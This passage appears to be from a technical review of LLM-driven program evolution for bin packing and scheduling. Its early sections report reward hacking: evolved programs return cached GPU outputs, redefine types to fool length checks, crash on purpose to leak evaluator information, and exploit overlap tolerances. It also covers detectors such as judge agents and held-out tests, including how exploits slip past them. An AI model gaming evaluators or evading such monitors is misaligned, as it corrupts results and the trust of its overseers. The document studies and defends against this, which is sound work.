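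Run times can be implausible too. Early runs in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) showed speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because GPU programs returned stored outputs after the first timed call. The team now requires separate timings with and without stored results where storing them is legitimate.

Failed programs are also worth reading. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs that evolved heuristics, including rules for online bin packing. In 120 of 131 failed evaluations, the error message revealed the location of the evaluator's file. The auditors looked for programs that used this location, read files outside their own folder or inspected the code that called them, and found none. In two packing runs, however, the model had written programs that crashed on purpose to get information back. One program simulated about 150 rules on sequences it had generated itself, then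 put their ranking in its error message. Neither run extracted hidden data, but an error message could just as easily carry item sizes.

### From a suspicious score to a clean archive

Before investigating a suspicious program, the user should stop the search from using it as a parent. A short suspension does little harm if the program turns out to be sound. Comparing the program with its parent shows which edit produced the jump in score. Scoring both with independently written code then shows whether the gain is real. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) advises users to specify what happens when independent evidence disagrees with the score. That rule is easier to set before a run than when an exciting result depends on it.

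If the program is an exploit, the user should trace its ancestors back to the first one that used the trick, then set aside that program and all its descendants. This stops the trick from spreading through those programs but may miss copies elsewhere, because prompts usually include high-scoring programs besides the parent and can pass the trick to unrelated lineages. The user should also check any notes or summaries the system has written about successful strategies for the trick.

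The next step is to repair the evaluator and test the repair. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) keeps a set of cases in which its evaluator disagreed with a more trusted external one. The system accepts a patch only if it resolves more of these cases without breaking those that already worked. In a circle-packing run, the original evaluator didn't check whether circles stayed inside the square or overlapped. The first patch added both checks but tolerated an overlap of 10⁻⁸, which later programs exploited. For bin packing, the stored cases should include valid programs such as Best Fit, so that a stricter evaluator doesn't reject correct packings.

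The user can then rescore every program with the repaired evaluator. This should include programs no longer in the archive, because exploits may have pushed good ones out. In the longest run of *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, for example, the search did not retain the valid program that the team later reported as its result. A complete log keeps such programs available, and rescoring them takes no new calls to the language model.

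If valid programs from several lineages survive, the search can continue from them. If almost none do, it is better to go back to a copy of the archive saved before the first exploit. If the exploit appeared at iteration 400 and was found at iteration 460, the search loses 60 iterations. A complete restart makes sense when the repair adds a constraint that all the earlier programs ignored, because those programs would be poor examples for the new task.

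### Eleven mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes in detail how users deal with exploits. A Google DeepMind team gave AlphaEvolve to 11 outside mathematicians, who created more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The team interviewed the mathematicians after three or four weeks of use and analysed their messages in a shared channel.

Before launching an experiment, users could test the starting program and the evaluator in a sandbox. A critique agent, a language model with a list of exploits that AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen, also checked the setup for weaknesses that could be exploited. Users said it helped them find flaws in their evaluators sooner.

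Exploits still appeared often. One user reported the redefined list type mentioned earlier, which let a program set the length that the evaluator measured. Another said that often, when they thought a run was doing well, "it was cheating". The critique agent can check only for patterns on its list, and it reviews the setup before the search has produced any programs. The search may then generate tens of thousands of programs, and it will reward any that exploits a fault missing from the list.

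They rarely noticed exploits by reading code, since a program could run to more than 1,000 lines. Instead, they looked at the objects that the programs produced, such as sets of points or networks, and at plots of them. They also checked whether gains in the score were larger than chance or rounding could explain. Similarly, a packing search could draw the filled bins for one short sequence of items whenever a new program gets the best score, which would make a missing item easy to see.

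After the first day, users tended to check their runs once a day or less. An exploit can take over an archive within a dozen rounds, so automatic alarms have to monitor the run between checks. Many users also did short trial runs first and fixed the loopholes they found before starting a run of several days.

It isn't possible to tell from the study how common exploits are. The team calls them frequent but doesn't say how many of the 2,300 experiments contained one, and interviews miss any that nobody noticed. The team also didn't compare experiments with and without the critique agent, so users' approval is the only evidence that it works. The team logged every configuration and every tree of candidate programs, so a later study could count exploits directly.

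### A second agent that vets parents

Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, inspects programs automatically during the run. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits cannot become parents.

The team tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem with two runs per setting and a fixed budget of 40 million tokens. The second agent's token use counted toward that budget. In some settings, the agents writing the programs could also consult a database of earlier attempts. For runs without the second agent, the team discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best.

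| Model and access to earlier attempts | Best score without second agent | Best score with it | Programs without it | Programs with it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, no access | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 452 | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, access | 2.63599 | 2.63110 | 742 | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, no access | 2.63586 | 2.62721 | 110 | 101 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, access | 2.63598 | 2.61232 | 90 | 87 | 0% |

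The second agent did not raise the best score in any setting. With the stronger model, it also reduced the number of programs by about a quarter. Two runs are too few to tell whether the lower scores are due to the smaller number of programs or to chance.

The results also show that an exploit doesn't always ruin a run. Without the second agent, the stronger model produced scores above 10¹⁰, but the same runs also reached 2.63599. The paper doesn't report when the exploits appeared; they may have come late, or enough parents may have come from other islands.

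Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models. They also don't report error rates for the second agent, so it may have flagged valid programs and missed some exploits. On this task, a gate at 2.877 and an exact overlap check would take less compute and be more reliable. An agent that reads code is more useful when the user can't write such a check.

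### Held-out tests, model judges and file changes

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, measured error rates for three ways of detecting exploits. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. To detect exploits, they held back 30% of each problem's tests (up to ten), watched for changes to the test files, and had language models judge the submitted code. People then reviewed the submissions that any method flagged.

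Three agents together produced 14 submissions that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were exploits, three were shortcuts that work only for some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Another three shortcuts passed both the visible and the held-out tests.

Watching the test files was less useful. On problems with sound tests, it raised six alarms, five for deleted files and one for an edited file. All six involved Gemini CLI, and its submitted solution was correct each time.

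Model judges did best. Among 308 submissions that included 12 exploits, GPT-5 missed two and raised three false alarms. Four of these five errors involved problems whose tests were wrong or rejected some correct answers. With only 12 exploits, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. People only spot-checked the submissions that no method flagged, so the count of 12 may also leave out some exploits.

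In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected only 45% of exploits when it judged cases one at a time. Models did better when they saw several cases together, so a program search could show the judge a suspicious program alongside its parent and a few ordinary programs.

The EvilGenie results apply only partly to program search. A stored answer looks much the same in both settings, and held-out instances will usually expose it. But a coding agent submits one solution, while a search may try a thousand programs. If 8% of those are exploits, as in one Vesper setting, a judge that misses one in six lets about 13 through, and a single one can take over the archive. Exploits that get through also become parents, so the search can gradually find others that the judge fails to recognise. Gabor and colleagues also count a shortcut that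 works only on typical inputs as misbehaviour, but a packing heuristic is supposed to be such a shortcut, so a judge for program search needs a definition of an exploit that fits the task.

### When selection reduces exploitation

These cases might suggest that selecting on a score always produces exploits, and that longer searches produce more. An earlier study, in an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, supports this view. Agents spent 100 steps making GPU kernels faster in isolation, and the team then measured whether the kernels sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a gain in isolation but none in training rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Part of the rise may occur because a kernel counts only once it is faster in isolation, and more kernels reach that point as the search continues. Some kernels may also be faster on the test input without exploiting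 the evaluator, which is closer to distribution shift.

The team also had the model review the search for signs of exploitation whenever the score improved. On the kernel tasks, this lowered the exploitation rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ten optimisation problems, where the rate measures overfitting to the public instances, it rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. The review only added a warning to later prompts and could not block a program.

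Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found a trend in the opposite direction. Their system, AIDE², evolves the code of an agent that searches for better programs. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven. The team then tested the original agent and two of its descendants on GPU kernels, a type of task that had not been used to select the rewrites.

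The test covered 38 pairs, each with one kernel and one training program. A pair counted as an exploit if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The exploit rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the agent accepted at step 47 and 32% for the agent accepted at step 85. An agent that people had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

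These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 pairs. The overall fall is probably more than chance, but the last step is only three pairs, and all the evolved agents come from a single run.

The most likely explanation is that AIDE² selected agents on a score they could not see. Each agent searched with a visible score, but AIDE² then graded it by how well its chosen solutions did on hidden data, so an agent gained nothing from solutions that exploited only the visible score. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score. The final agent also includes, in every prompt that asks its language model for code, a statement that a private test will decide the result. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the fall.

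*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) also found no increase in exploits from selection. In that study, a language model chose each of an agent's steps from several proposals. A judge flagged only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and no setting differed significantly from its baseline. The model did not use the final test score to choose steps, so the selection did not directly reward exploiting the tests.

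The takeover arithmetic still holds when a search selects on a faulty score, but AIDE² provides evidence that selecting on a separate, hidden score can favour agents that exploit less. A packing search could likewise admit a new parent only if it also does well under a second evaluator, whose results never appear in the prompts. That evaluator can have faults of its own, and it becomes less independent of the search with each decision based on its scores. After 99 proposals, the hidden scores in AIDE² were no longer an independent test, so Srikanth and colleagues measured the final agents on tasks not used in the selection.

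## Testing the winner on inputs unlike those it was evolved on

Testing a program on fresh instances from the familiar distribution can't measure the loss from distribution shift, the gap D − U. That also requires testing it on inputs chosen to differ from the search set. Online bin packing has an unusually broad published test of this kind, and the evolved rules are short enough that their code helps explain why they fail.

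### The evolved packing rules at home

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved packing rules, three from FunSearch and two from the EoH study, with five hand-written ones.

| Rule | Source | Item sizes in the search | Bin capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 | FunSearch | Uniform, 20 to 100 | 150 |
| FS2 | FunSearch | Uniform, 20 to 100 | 150 |
| FSW | FunSearch | Weibull | 100 |
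| EoH | EoH | Weibull | 100 |
| EoC | EoH without the plain-language descriptions | Weibull | 100 |

Uniform sizes here are whole numbers, all equally likely. The Weibull distribution has a single peak, and about 90% of items are between 20 and 70.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* says that FunSearch evolved its rules for uniform item sizes on 20 instances of 120 items each. Sim and colleagues give both 5 and 20 as the number of instances, but 5 is the number for FSW, which was evolved on instances of 5,000 items. FunSearch normally returns the program with the best search score, but for the uniform sizes the team chose the winner on 20 separate instances of 250 items. The team then tested the winner, FS1, on four public datasets, OR1 to OR4, which have 20 instances each and range from 120 to 1,000 items per instance. Liu and colleagues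 evolved the EoH rule on five Weibull instances and tested it on six sets of five.

On these familiar distributions the evolved rules win clearly. The table gives excess bins in percent, as Sim and colleagues measured them.

| Rule | Uniform, 120 items (OR1) | Uniform, 1,000 items (OR4) | Weibull, 1,000 items | Weibull, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 4.63 | 4.00 |
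| FS1 | 5.30 | 2.47 | – | – |
| FS2 | 5.20 | 3.84 | – | – |
| FSW | – | – | 3.66 | 0.37 |
| EoH | – | – | 2.18 | 0.56 |

FS1's lead over Best Fit grows from 0.5 points with 120 items to 2.5 with 1,000. The FunSearch team took this as evidence that the rule generalises, but tested it only on sequences at least as long as those in the search. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reports results for FS1 on 1,000 instances at each of many lengths, and FS1 loses to Best Fit below about 90 items. The rule leaves space in bins for later items, and that space stays empty when the sequence ends early.

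### The same rules on 6,064 other instances

Sim and colleagues then ran all ten rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Bin capacities range from 50 to 1.5 million, and sequence lengths from 27 to a million items. The hand-written rules were Best Fit, First Fit, Next Fit (which keeps only one bin open), Worst Fit (which uses the emptiest open bin) and Almost Worst Fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first).

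The study used three measures. The first was average excess bins. The second, Falkenauer's fitness, rewards a packing for having some very full bins rather than many equally full ones, and it showed much the same pattern as excess bins. The third was the share of instances on which a rule used the fewest bins among the ten rules, with ties counting as wins.

Best Fit came first overall and had the lowest excess, alone or tied, on ten of the 12 datasets. The evolved rules did as follows:

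- FS1 came second overall. It was close to Best Fit on most datasets but never won one outright.
- EoC came fourth and was the best rule on the one Weibull dataset in the suite.
- FS2 was the best rule on one dataset, Scholl-1, but ranked eighth overall.
- The EoH rule won no dataset. The paper also puts it eighth, so one of the two rankings must be a slip.
- FSW had the highest excess on every dataset. It matched or beat the other nine rules on a single instance out of 6,064.

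FSW came within 0.4% of the lower bound on inputs like those it was evolved on, but on the other datasets its overall excess was 113.21%, meaning it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. Best Fit's overall excess was 5.85%. The paper describes these overall figures as sums over the datasets, but they must be averages, because Best Fit's excess on the Schwerin-1 dataset alone is 9.6%. It isn't clear whether the averages weight each dataset or each instance equally, which could matter because 3,840 of the instances come from one dataset.

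### Multiplying every size by 1,000

Much of the failure can be worked out from the code. FS1 looks only at the gap, which is the room a bin would have left after taking the item. For whole-number sizes its priorities are:

| Gap | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

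FS1 puts each item in a bin where it leaves a gap of 7 or less, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses a bin where the gap will be at least 22. An empty bin always qualifies, because even the largest item leaves 50 of its 150 units free. FS1 therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. This makes sense on the inputs it was evolved on, where the smallest item is 20 and almost all such gaps would stay empty.

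When several bins have the same priority, the fixed code takes the first in the list. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and the open bins have room for 55, 100 and 45, in that order. Placing the item would leave gaps of 15, 60 and 5, and FS1 picks the last bin. Without that bin, it would pick the one with room for 100, to avoid a useless gap of 15.

Multiplying every size and the capacity by 1,000, as a switch from metres to millimetres would, changes the gaps to 15,000, 60,000 and 5,000. All three have priority 0.99, so FS1 takes the first bin and leaves a gap of 15,000, which no item can fill because the smallest is now 20,000. Only an exact fit still scores higher, so FS1 behaves like First Fit with a preference for exact fits, and its excess on OR4 should rise from 2.47% towards First Fit's 5.23%. Best Fit makes the same choices at both scales because multiplying every gap by 1,000 doesn't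 change which is smallest.

This also suggests why FS1 came second in the benchmark. Nine of the 12 datasets have capacities of 1,000 or more, so a gap of 21 is at most 2.1% of a bin, compared with 14% in the bins FS1 was evolved on. On those nine datasets, FS1 mostly behaves like First Fit, which is a good general rule. On Schwerin-1, for example, the two have the same excess. FS1's high rank may therefore be due more to its similarity to First Fit than to anything FunSearch discovered.

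Scaling changes FS2 in a worse way. FS2 gives each bin a score of 1,000 − b(b − s), where b is the bin's room and s is the item's size. It then multiplies the fullest bin's score by s and subtracts (b − s)⁴. On inputs like those it was evolved on, a tight fit leaves the first score positive, so the multiplication raises the fullest bin's score above the others. After scaling, b(b − s) is far above 1,000 unless the fit is exact, so the first score is negative and the multiplication lowers it further. The rule then avoids the fullest bin and may open a new one.

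Thresholds that depend on the items would avoid the problem. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) set the thresholds based on the smallest item size, x, in *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, the slides for an earlier talk. A fit is tight if the gap is at most x/3, and otherwise the gap must exceed x + 1. With x = 20, the thresholds are 6.7 and 21, almost exactly FS1's constants.

### The powers in the Weibull rule

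FSW uses a formula. If m is the largest room in any bin, which is the capacity because an empty bin is always available, each bin gets the score

(b − m)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

The rule reverses the sign for every bin that isn't an exact fit, so a low value is good among those bins. It then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

Multiplying all sizes by k multiplies the term (b − m)²/s by k, leaves b²/s² unchanged and divides b²/s³ by k, so the relative weights of the terms depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose an item has size 10, the capacity is 100, and there are two bins, one with room for 85 and one empty. The formula gives 102 for the part-filled bin and 110 for the empty one. The lower value is better, so it favours the part-filled bin. With every size multiplied by 1,000, the values become about 22,572 and 100, and the formula strongly favours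 the empty bin. Subtracting the neighbour's score complicates the final choice, but it can't restore the influence of the other two terms.

A reader can check whether any evolved formula might be sensitive to scale by adding up, in each term, the powers of all the quantities measured in units of size, counting those in a denominator as negative. If the terms have different totals, the rule can behave differently at another scale. The three terms in FSW have totals of 1, 0 and −1.

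Liu and colleagues' results fit this analysis. They tested the rules at bin capacities of 100 and 500, and Best Fit's excess hardly differed between the two, which suggests that the items grew along with the bins.

| Rule | 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 1,000 items, capacity 500 | 10,000 items, capacity 100 | 10,000 items, capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 4.87 | 4.50 | 4.09 | 3.95 |
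| FSW | 3.78 | 6.75 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| EoH | 2.24 | 2.13 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

FSW's excess roughly doubled, and with 1,000 items FSW did worse than Best Fit. The EoH rule was almost unaffected. Multiplying all sizes by k multiplies its main term, (s/b)√(b − s), by √k for every bin, so that term still ranks the bins in the same order.

Scale can't be the whole explanation, since the EoH rule also did badly on the broad suite. Both Weibull rules open new bins while older ones still have room, and rely on later items to fill the gaps exactly. Exact fits are common with 5,000 items and only 100 possible sizes, but rare when a few hundred items have sizes in the thousands.

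EoC can't waste space in this way. Its last line gives empty bins a priority of minus infinity, which makes it an AnyFit rule, like Best Fit and First Fit. Under such a rule, no two bins can both be half full or less, because the first item in the later bin would have fitted into the earlier one. EoC therefore uses at most one bin more than twice the lower bound. This limit probably helps to explain its fourth place. It also rules out the 148.63% excess that Liu and colleagues report for EoC on 1,000 Weibull items, so they must have run different code from the version that Sim and colleagues print.

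### Retuning the constants

Retuning the constants might help if they are the weak point. Sim and colleagues tried this with irace, an automatic tuning program, using 5,000 evaluations for each rule except EoC. For EoC, they checked every combination of values for its two constants and found no improvement. They tuned each rule on five instances from the distribution on which it had evolved.

FS1 got much worse on the kind of inputs it was evolved on. Its excess rose from 4.19% to 6.06% on OR2 and from 2.47% to 5.16% on OR4, where it now did worse than Best Fit. The other rules' results barely changed.

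This looks like overfitting to a tiny sample. An instance with 120 items needs about 48 bins, so saving one bin changes that instance's result by about 2.1 points and the average over five instances by 0.42 points. FS1 leads Best Fit on OR1 by only 0.51 points. If the tuning instances were that short, a setting that saved a single bin by luck would have looked almost as good as one with FS1's real advantage. FunSearch used four times as many instances and a separate selection set.

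On the broad suite, tuning improved FSW's excess by 0.88% and FS2's by 0.63%, but worsened FS1's by 2.50% and the EoH rule's by 1.01%. Sim and colleagues tuned only on the home distributions, so their experiment doesn't show, as they conclude, that the rules are too specialised for any amount of tuning to help.

Herrmann and Pallez did tune for new distributions, using a simpler rule with two constants, a and b. It puts an item into the fullest bin if the gap left would be at most a. Otherwise it picks a bin where the gap would be at least b, or opens a new bin if there is none. With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule beat FS1 by 0.71% and Best Fit by 2.71% on the uniform distribution. A variant for Weibull items beat FSW by 0.12% and Best Fit by 3.39%. They then chose new constants for several other uniform and Weibull distributions, and the best variant again beat every rule in the comparison.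 That comparison favours their rule because the evolved rules kept their old constants, but it suggests that the strategy behind the evolved rules transfers to other distributions even though their constants don't. All their experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop.

### Changing only the order of the items

In another experiment, Sim and colleagues searched for instances on which a chosen rule needed fewer bins than all the others. They drew item sizes uniformly from 20 to 100 and used an evolutionary algorithm to rearrange the items. They found 100 such instances for every rule except Next Fit, for which they found none. Each of nine quite different rules can therefore be the best, depending on the order in which items arrive.

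They then ran each rule on the 800 instances evolved for the others. FS2 came within 1% of the best result on 28% of them, FS1 on 20%, Best Fit on 12% and FSW on none. FS2 led here but ranked eighth on the broad suite, probably because all the item sizes in this test came from the distribution FunSearch had used to evolve it. FS2 performs much better on items in an unfamiliar order than on items of unfamiliar sizes.

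### The case for specialists

Defenders of the evolved rules can reply that the rules were meant to work only on the kind of input they were tailored to. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* predicts that such "automatically tailored algorithms" will become common. Herrmann and Pallez, who are otherwise critical of FunSearch's claims, say it is unsurprising that rules fitted to one distribution do poorly on others. They add that their own rule has the same limitation once its constants are fixed.

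The reply is fair as long as the inputs stay the same. On 10,000 Weibull items, FSW's excess is 3.63 points lower than Best Fit's, a saving that would matter to a large warehouse, but on the broad suite it is 107.36 points higher. If every sequence counts equally, FSW loses its average advantage once about 3.3% of sequences resemble the suite. A user who wants a specialist therefore has to know the inputs very well.

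Sim and colleagues also weigh the benefit of specialists against their cost, citing an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. Cost is less of a concern for EoH, which needed far fewer model queries.

Many of the benchmark's datasets come from offline packing, where all the items are known in advance, and the team shuffled them to imitate an online stream. Real streams may have daily patterns that shuffling destroys. The datasets also differ from the distributions the rules evolved on in capacity, length and mix of sizes all at once, so we can't tell from the overall scores which change hurt performance. Converting sizes to the unit used in the search could remove part of the scale problem, but the study didn't test the rules that way. The rules also date from 2023 and 2024 and evolved on one distribution each, so we can't tell from the results how well a current system would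 do if it searched on a mix of distributions.

### Three-dimensional packing and scheduling

In *Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search*, Quan, Sun and López-Ibáñez (2025) used EoH to evolve programs that pack boxes into containers. They searched on the first 20 instances of a 47-instance benchmark and tested on the other 27. The best program used 7.6% more containers than an exact solver on the search instances and 15.4% more on the test instances. This difference looks at first like overfitting, and they interpreted it that way.

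S-GRASP, a hand-written greedy method in the same comparison, casts doubt on that reading. Its gap also widened, from 6.8% to 16.1%, even though it was not evolved on the first 20 instances. The later instances are probably harder for greedy methods. The evolved programs' average results worsened somewhat more, from about 8.5% to between 19% and 20%, so some overfitting is still possible.

Quan and colleagues also built a stronger solver by putting the evolved scoring function into a human-designed search framework. Its total was 0.8% above the exact solver's on the basic problem. The gap grew to 1.1% when every box needed full support from below, 3.2% when certain boxes had to travel separately, and 3.6% with both constraints. One hand-written method matched the exact solver under the support constraint, and another was 1.4% above it under the separation constraint. Adding a constraint can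 therefore be as large a shift as changing the distribution of sizes.

Results in scheduling are more encouraging. *DSevolve* (2026) evolves a set of dispatching rules, which decide which job a machine takes next, and a selector that switches between them. The selector trained on small factory problems and then ran unchanged on larger ones with up to 330 jobs. It beat every hand-written rule in the comparison on all 400 of the larger problems. The paper links this to the selector's inputs, which are ratios and normalised differences instead of raw counts. That explanation fits the analysis of FS1 and FSW, though running a version of the selector with raw counts would test it directly.

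*EvoDR* (2026) shows that whether evolved rules beat a simple one can depend on the instance. In an assembly scheduling problem where lower scores are better, the simple rule of taking the job with the earliest due date scored 14,040 on instance 3, while rules from FunSearch and EoH averaged 14,921 and 15,507. Both did better than the simple rule on the other five instances, and their averages over all six were clearly better. EoH's score on instance 3 varied by about 1,700 between runs, so its worse result there could be due to chance.

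### How to run a shift test

A shift test, like the final test, starts after the program is final. It should vary one property at a time, from values typical of the search set to values somewhat beyond the range the user expects.

| Property | What to change for a packing rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of items, such as 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 | FS1 loses to Best Fit on short sequences |
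| Scale | Multiply all sizes and the capacity by 10 and by 1,000 | FS1 turns into First Fit |
| Order | Sort the items, reverse them or group similar sizes | A rule waits for items that have already arrived |
| Mix | Add small items, remove common sizes or move the average | FSW opens bins for exact fits that never come |
| Load | Average item size relative to capacity | A rule leaves gaps that the larger items can't use |

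The scale test is the easiest because the right answer is known exactly and the user needs no new data. After rescaling, the program should put every item into the same bin as before. Even one difference means the program contains a constant that depends on the unit of measurement.

Presenting the same items in a different order can reverse the ranking of two rules. In the warehouse example, the separating rule beat Best Fit on 4, 4, 6, 6. If the 6s come first, Best Fit puts a 4 on top of each and uses two bins, while the separating rule still gives each 4 its own bin and uses four bins.

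Many scheduling rules do equally well when machines are mostly idle, so the test should include periods when jobs require more machine time than is available. CacheCraft's early policy failed this kind of test when the compression ratio rose.

After changing one property at a time, the user should try a few combinations, such as short sequences with many small items. Testing 100 instances at each of five values of each property takes only 2,500 runs per program. A fixed list of conditions can still miss the worst inputs, which an automatic search for hard instances may find.

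Every condition needs simple baselines run on the same instances. For packing, these should include Best Fit, First Fit, the program the search started from, and a two-constant rule like the one Herrmann and Pallez tuned. First Fit is useful even though Best Fit usually beats it, because it shows when an evolved rule has turned into First Fit.

Whether a program looks good can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *DynaSchedBench* (2026) tests language models that schedule jobs directly, and compares them with 24 dispatching rules that combine eight ways of choosing the next job with three ways of choosing a machine. On its measure, where lower is better, the best rule scores 1.11%, the median rule 1.94% and the worst 51.52%. A scheduler that scored 1.5% would beat most of the rules but lose to the best one. The fair baseline is the single rule that does best across the whole test,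 since a user could have deployed that rule instead.

For each condition, the report should give the program's average lead over the best baseline, its worst result, and the share of instances on which it loses. A program can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. On Schwerin-1, the EoH rule used the fewest bins, or tied for the fewest, on 81% of the instances, yet its average excess was 10.3%, compared with 9.6% for Best Fit. Each condition should have the same number of instances, because the worst result of 1,000 will usually be worse than the worst of 100.

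Average bin use is a good enough measure if only the yearly total matters, but a warehouse also needs enough bins every day. Suppose an evolved rule uses 3% fewer bins than Best Fit on 95 days out of 100 and 40% more on the other five. It saves 0.85% on average, but a warehouse that keeps 10% more bins than Best Fit needs would run out on those five days.

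## Searching for inputs that make the program fail

An automatic search for inputs that cause failures can run while the programs are still evolving, so that a program that fails on slightly different inputs loses its place in the archive.

### From the best average to the best worst case

The searches described so far look for the program with the best average score on the search set. To protect against shift, a search can look instead for the program that does best on the worst distribution within a set distance ε of the original one:

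h* = arg max_h min_{P: d(P, P₀) ≤ ε} (average score of h on P).

Here P₀ is the distribution the search set came from, and d measures how far apart two distributions are. The minimum finds the distribution on which each program h does worst. The maximum then picks the program whose worst result is best.

Suppose all of the warehouse's sequences are 4, 4, 6, 6, but a share of up to x could become 4, 4, 2. The separating rule has no excess on the current sequences, and its worst average excess is 100x percent. Best Fit's worst average excess is 50%, which occurs when nothing changes. The formula therefore selects the separating rule if x is below one half and Best Fit if x is above it. While the orders stay the same, Best Fit's average excess is 50 percentage points higher than the separating rule's, so ε should reflect the changes the user expects.

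### How RAISE finds hard instances

*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a search based on EoH. The true distribution is unknown, so the search instances replace it, and the minimum is taken over every instance within ε of at least one search instance.

The outer search keeps ten programs, and a language model writes new ones from scratch, by combining parents or by changing one parent. RAISE scores each program on a list of instances, which at first holds only the five search instances. Every five generations, an inner search, which uses no language model, looks for an instance on which the current best program does badly:

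1. It draws eight random vectors of 18 numbers. Nine of the numbers set how much to add or subtract of nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two separate peaks. Eight adjust the shapes, and the last changes the number of items by up to 10%.
2. It adds the shapes to the average size distribution of the search instances and pulls the result back if it is too far away.
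3. It draws a sequence of items from each distribution and runs the best program on it.
4. It keeps the four vectors that gave the worst results, recombines and perturbs them, and repeats the process for four generations in all.
5. It adds the worst instance to the list, and RAISE rescores all ten programs on the longer list.

The distance between two vectors is the mean absolute difference of their n entries:

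d(a, b) = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

If a proposed distribution p is further than ε from the nearest search instance b, RAISE replaces it with

b + (ε / d(p, b)) · (p − b).

For example, suppose the search sequences contain equal numbers of 4s and 6s, so the shares of sizes 2, 4 and 6 are (0, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose also that the inner search proposes the mix in the sequence 4, 4, 2, which is (1/3, 2/3, 0). The absolute differences add up to 1, and the distance is 1/3. With ε = 0.1, the formula keeps three tenths of the change and gives (0.1, 0.55, 0.35).

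In the packing experiments, bins have a capacity of 200 during the search and ε ranges from 0.001 to 0.010. The paper doesn't say whether the vector lists the share of items of each of the 200 possible sizes. If it does, ε = 0.002 lets 20% of the items change size, and ε = 0.010 imposes no limit because it is the largest possible distance. By a rough calculation, two samples of 5,000 items from the same Weibull distribution would already differ by about 0.001, the smallest ε.

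RAISE averages a program's scores over the list instead of taking the lowest, as the formula does. Liu, Figalli and colleagues explain that the lowest score can depend on a single odd instance, which makes selection unstable.

The inner search also measures difficulty by excess bins alone, so it can rate an instance as very hard even when no rule could do better on it. For example, if every item has size 6 and bins have capacity 10, each item needs its own bin and every rule has an excess of 67%. Adding this instance to the list would not favor any program over another. Measuring how much worse a program does than Best Fit on the same instance would avoid this problem.

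### Packing, scheduling and routing under shift

For bin packing, the search used five Weibull sequences of 5,000 items, and the tests used five other distributions. The table gives the percentage of excess bins for 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200.

| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
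| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 3.81 | 4.23 | 0.82 | 3.44 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.79 | 3.40 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 2.02 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.67 | 2.76 | 2.06 | 0.35 | 2.80 | 1.93 |

According to the abstract, existing methods degrade by up to 19 times under distribution shift. The only ratio of that size in the results is EoH's 5.30% on exponential items divided by the 0.27% of RAISE with ε = 0.005. This ratio compares two programs on the same test and doesn't measure how much worse EoH does outside its training distribution. Best Fit, a hand-designed heuristic, scores 0.30% on the same items.

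RAISE beat Best Fit on average with only two of the four values of ε. Liu, Figalli and colleagues used the best value, 0.002, for their other comparisons and do not mention using separate data to choose it. With that value, RAISE averages 1.95% over all 60 combinations of distribution, length and capacity, compared with 2.10% for Best Fit and 5.45% for EoH. RAISE therefore improves greatly on EoH but beats Best Fit by only 0.15 percentage points.

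RAISE lost to Best Fit at three of the four capacities with 1,000 items, but won at all four with 5,000 or 10,000. The paper attributes the losses to short sequences being easier to pack. Another possible reason is that the inner search never tried sequences that short, because it changes the length by at most 10%.

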